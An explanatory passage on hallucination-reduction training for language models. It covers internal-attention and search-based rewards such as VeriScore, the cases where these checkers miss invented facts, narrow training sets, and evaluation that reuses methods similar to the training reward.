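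*Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) also uses internal signals as a reward for training systems that retrieve documents. Earlier work mostly used such signals to detect false answers afterwards or to steer the model while it wrote.

A probe might detect that the model is guessing a birthday even if no website gives the right date. It is less likely to detect a misconception that the model has thoroughly learned, because the activations may look the same as for a true belief. Search can correct a popular myth but finds nothing about a private date.

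### What checkers miss

The two kinds of search-based reward make opposite mistakes when evidence is missing. VeriScore treats an unsupported claim as a failure, so the policy loses reward for stating obscure truths. The contradiction test accepts the claim, so an invented birthday earns full reward if no retrieved page gives the real one. Neither can determine whether a claim about someone's private motives or an unrecorded conversation is true.

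The training sets also leave out many of the subjects that models have learned least about. Tian and colleagues chose people and medical conditions with Wikipedia pages. Chen, Asai and colleagues discarded any prompt for which they found fewer than three documents. Models may learn general caution from the remaining subjects, but the training never penalises an invented fact about a person with no web presence.

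More sources don't help if they repeat the same mistake. A policy that learns from a faulty page will state the error confidently, and a test that uses the same page will mark it correct. Several of these teams also measured success with methods similar to their training reward. Prasad and colleagues used Gemini both to label their training data and to count the remaining hallucinations, although they also audited its labels by hand. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues ran VeriScore with different models in training and testing, but kept the same basic procedure. Their revised paper of July 2026 still has no human validation. They say it would cost too much, citing an estimate of $4 per answer from Min and colleagues, who developed FActScore.

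Developers' own figures don't show which method works best either. For example, OpenAI reported fewer hallucinated claims from GPT-5.5 Instant than from GPT-5.3 Instant, but that comparison doesn't show whether checked rewards, better raters or something else caused the drop.
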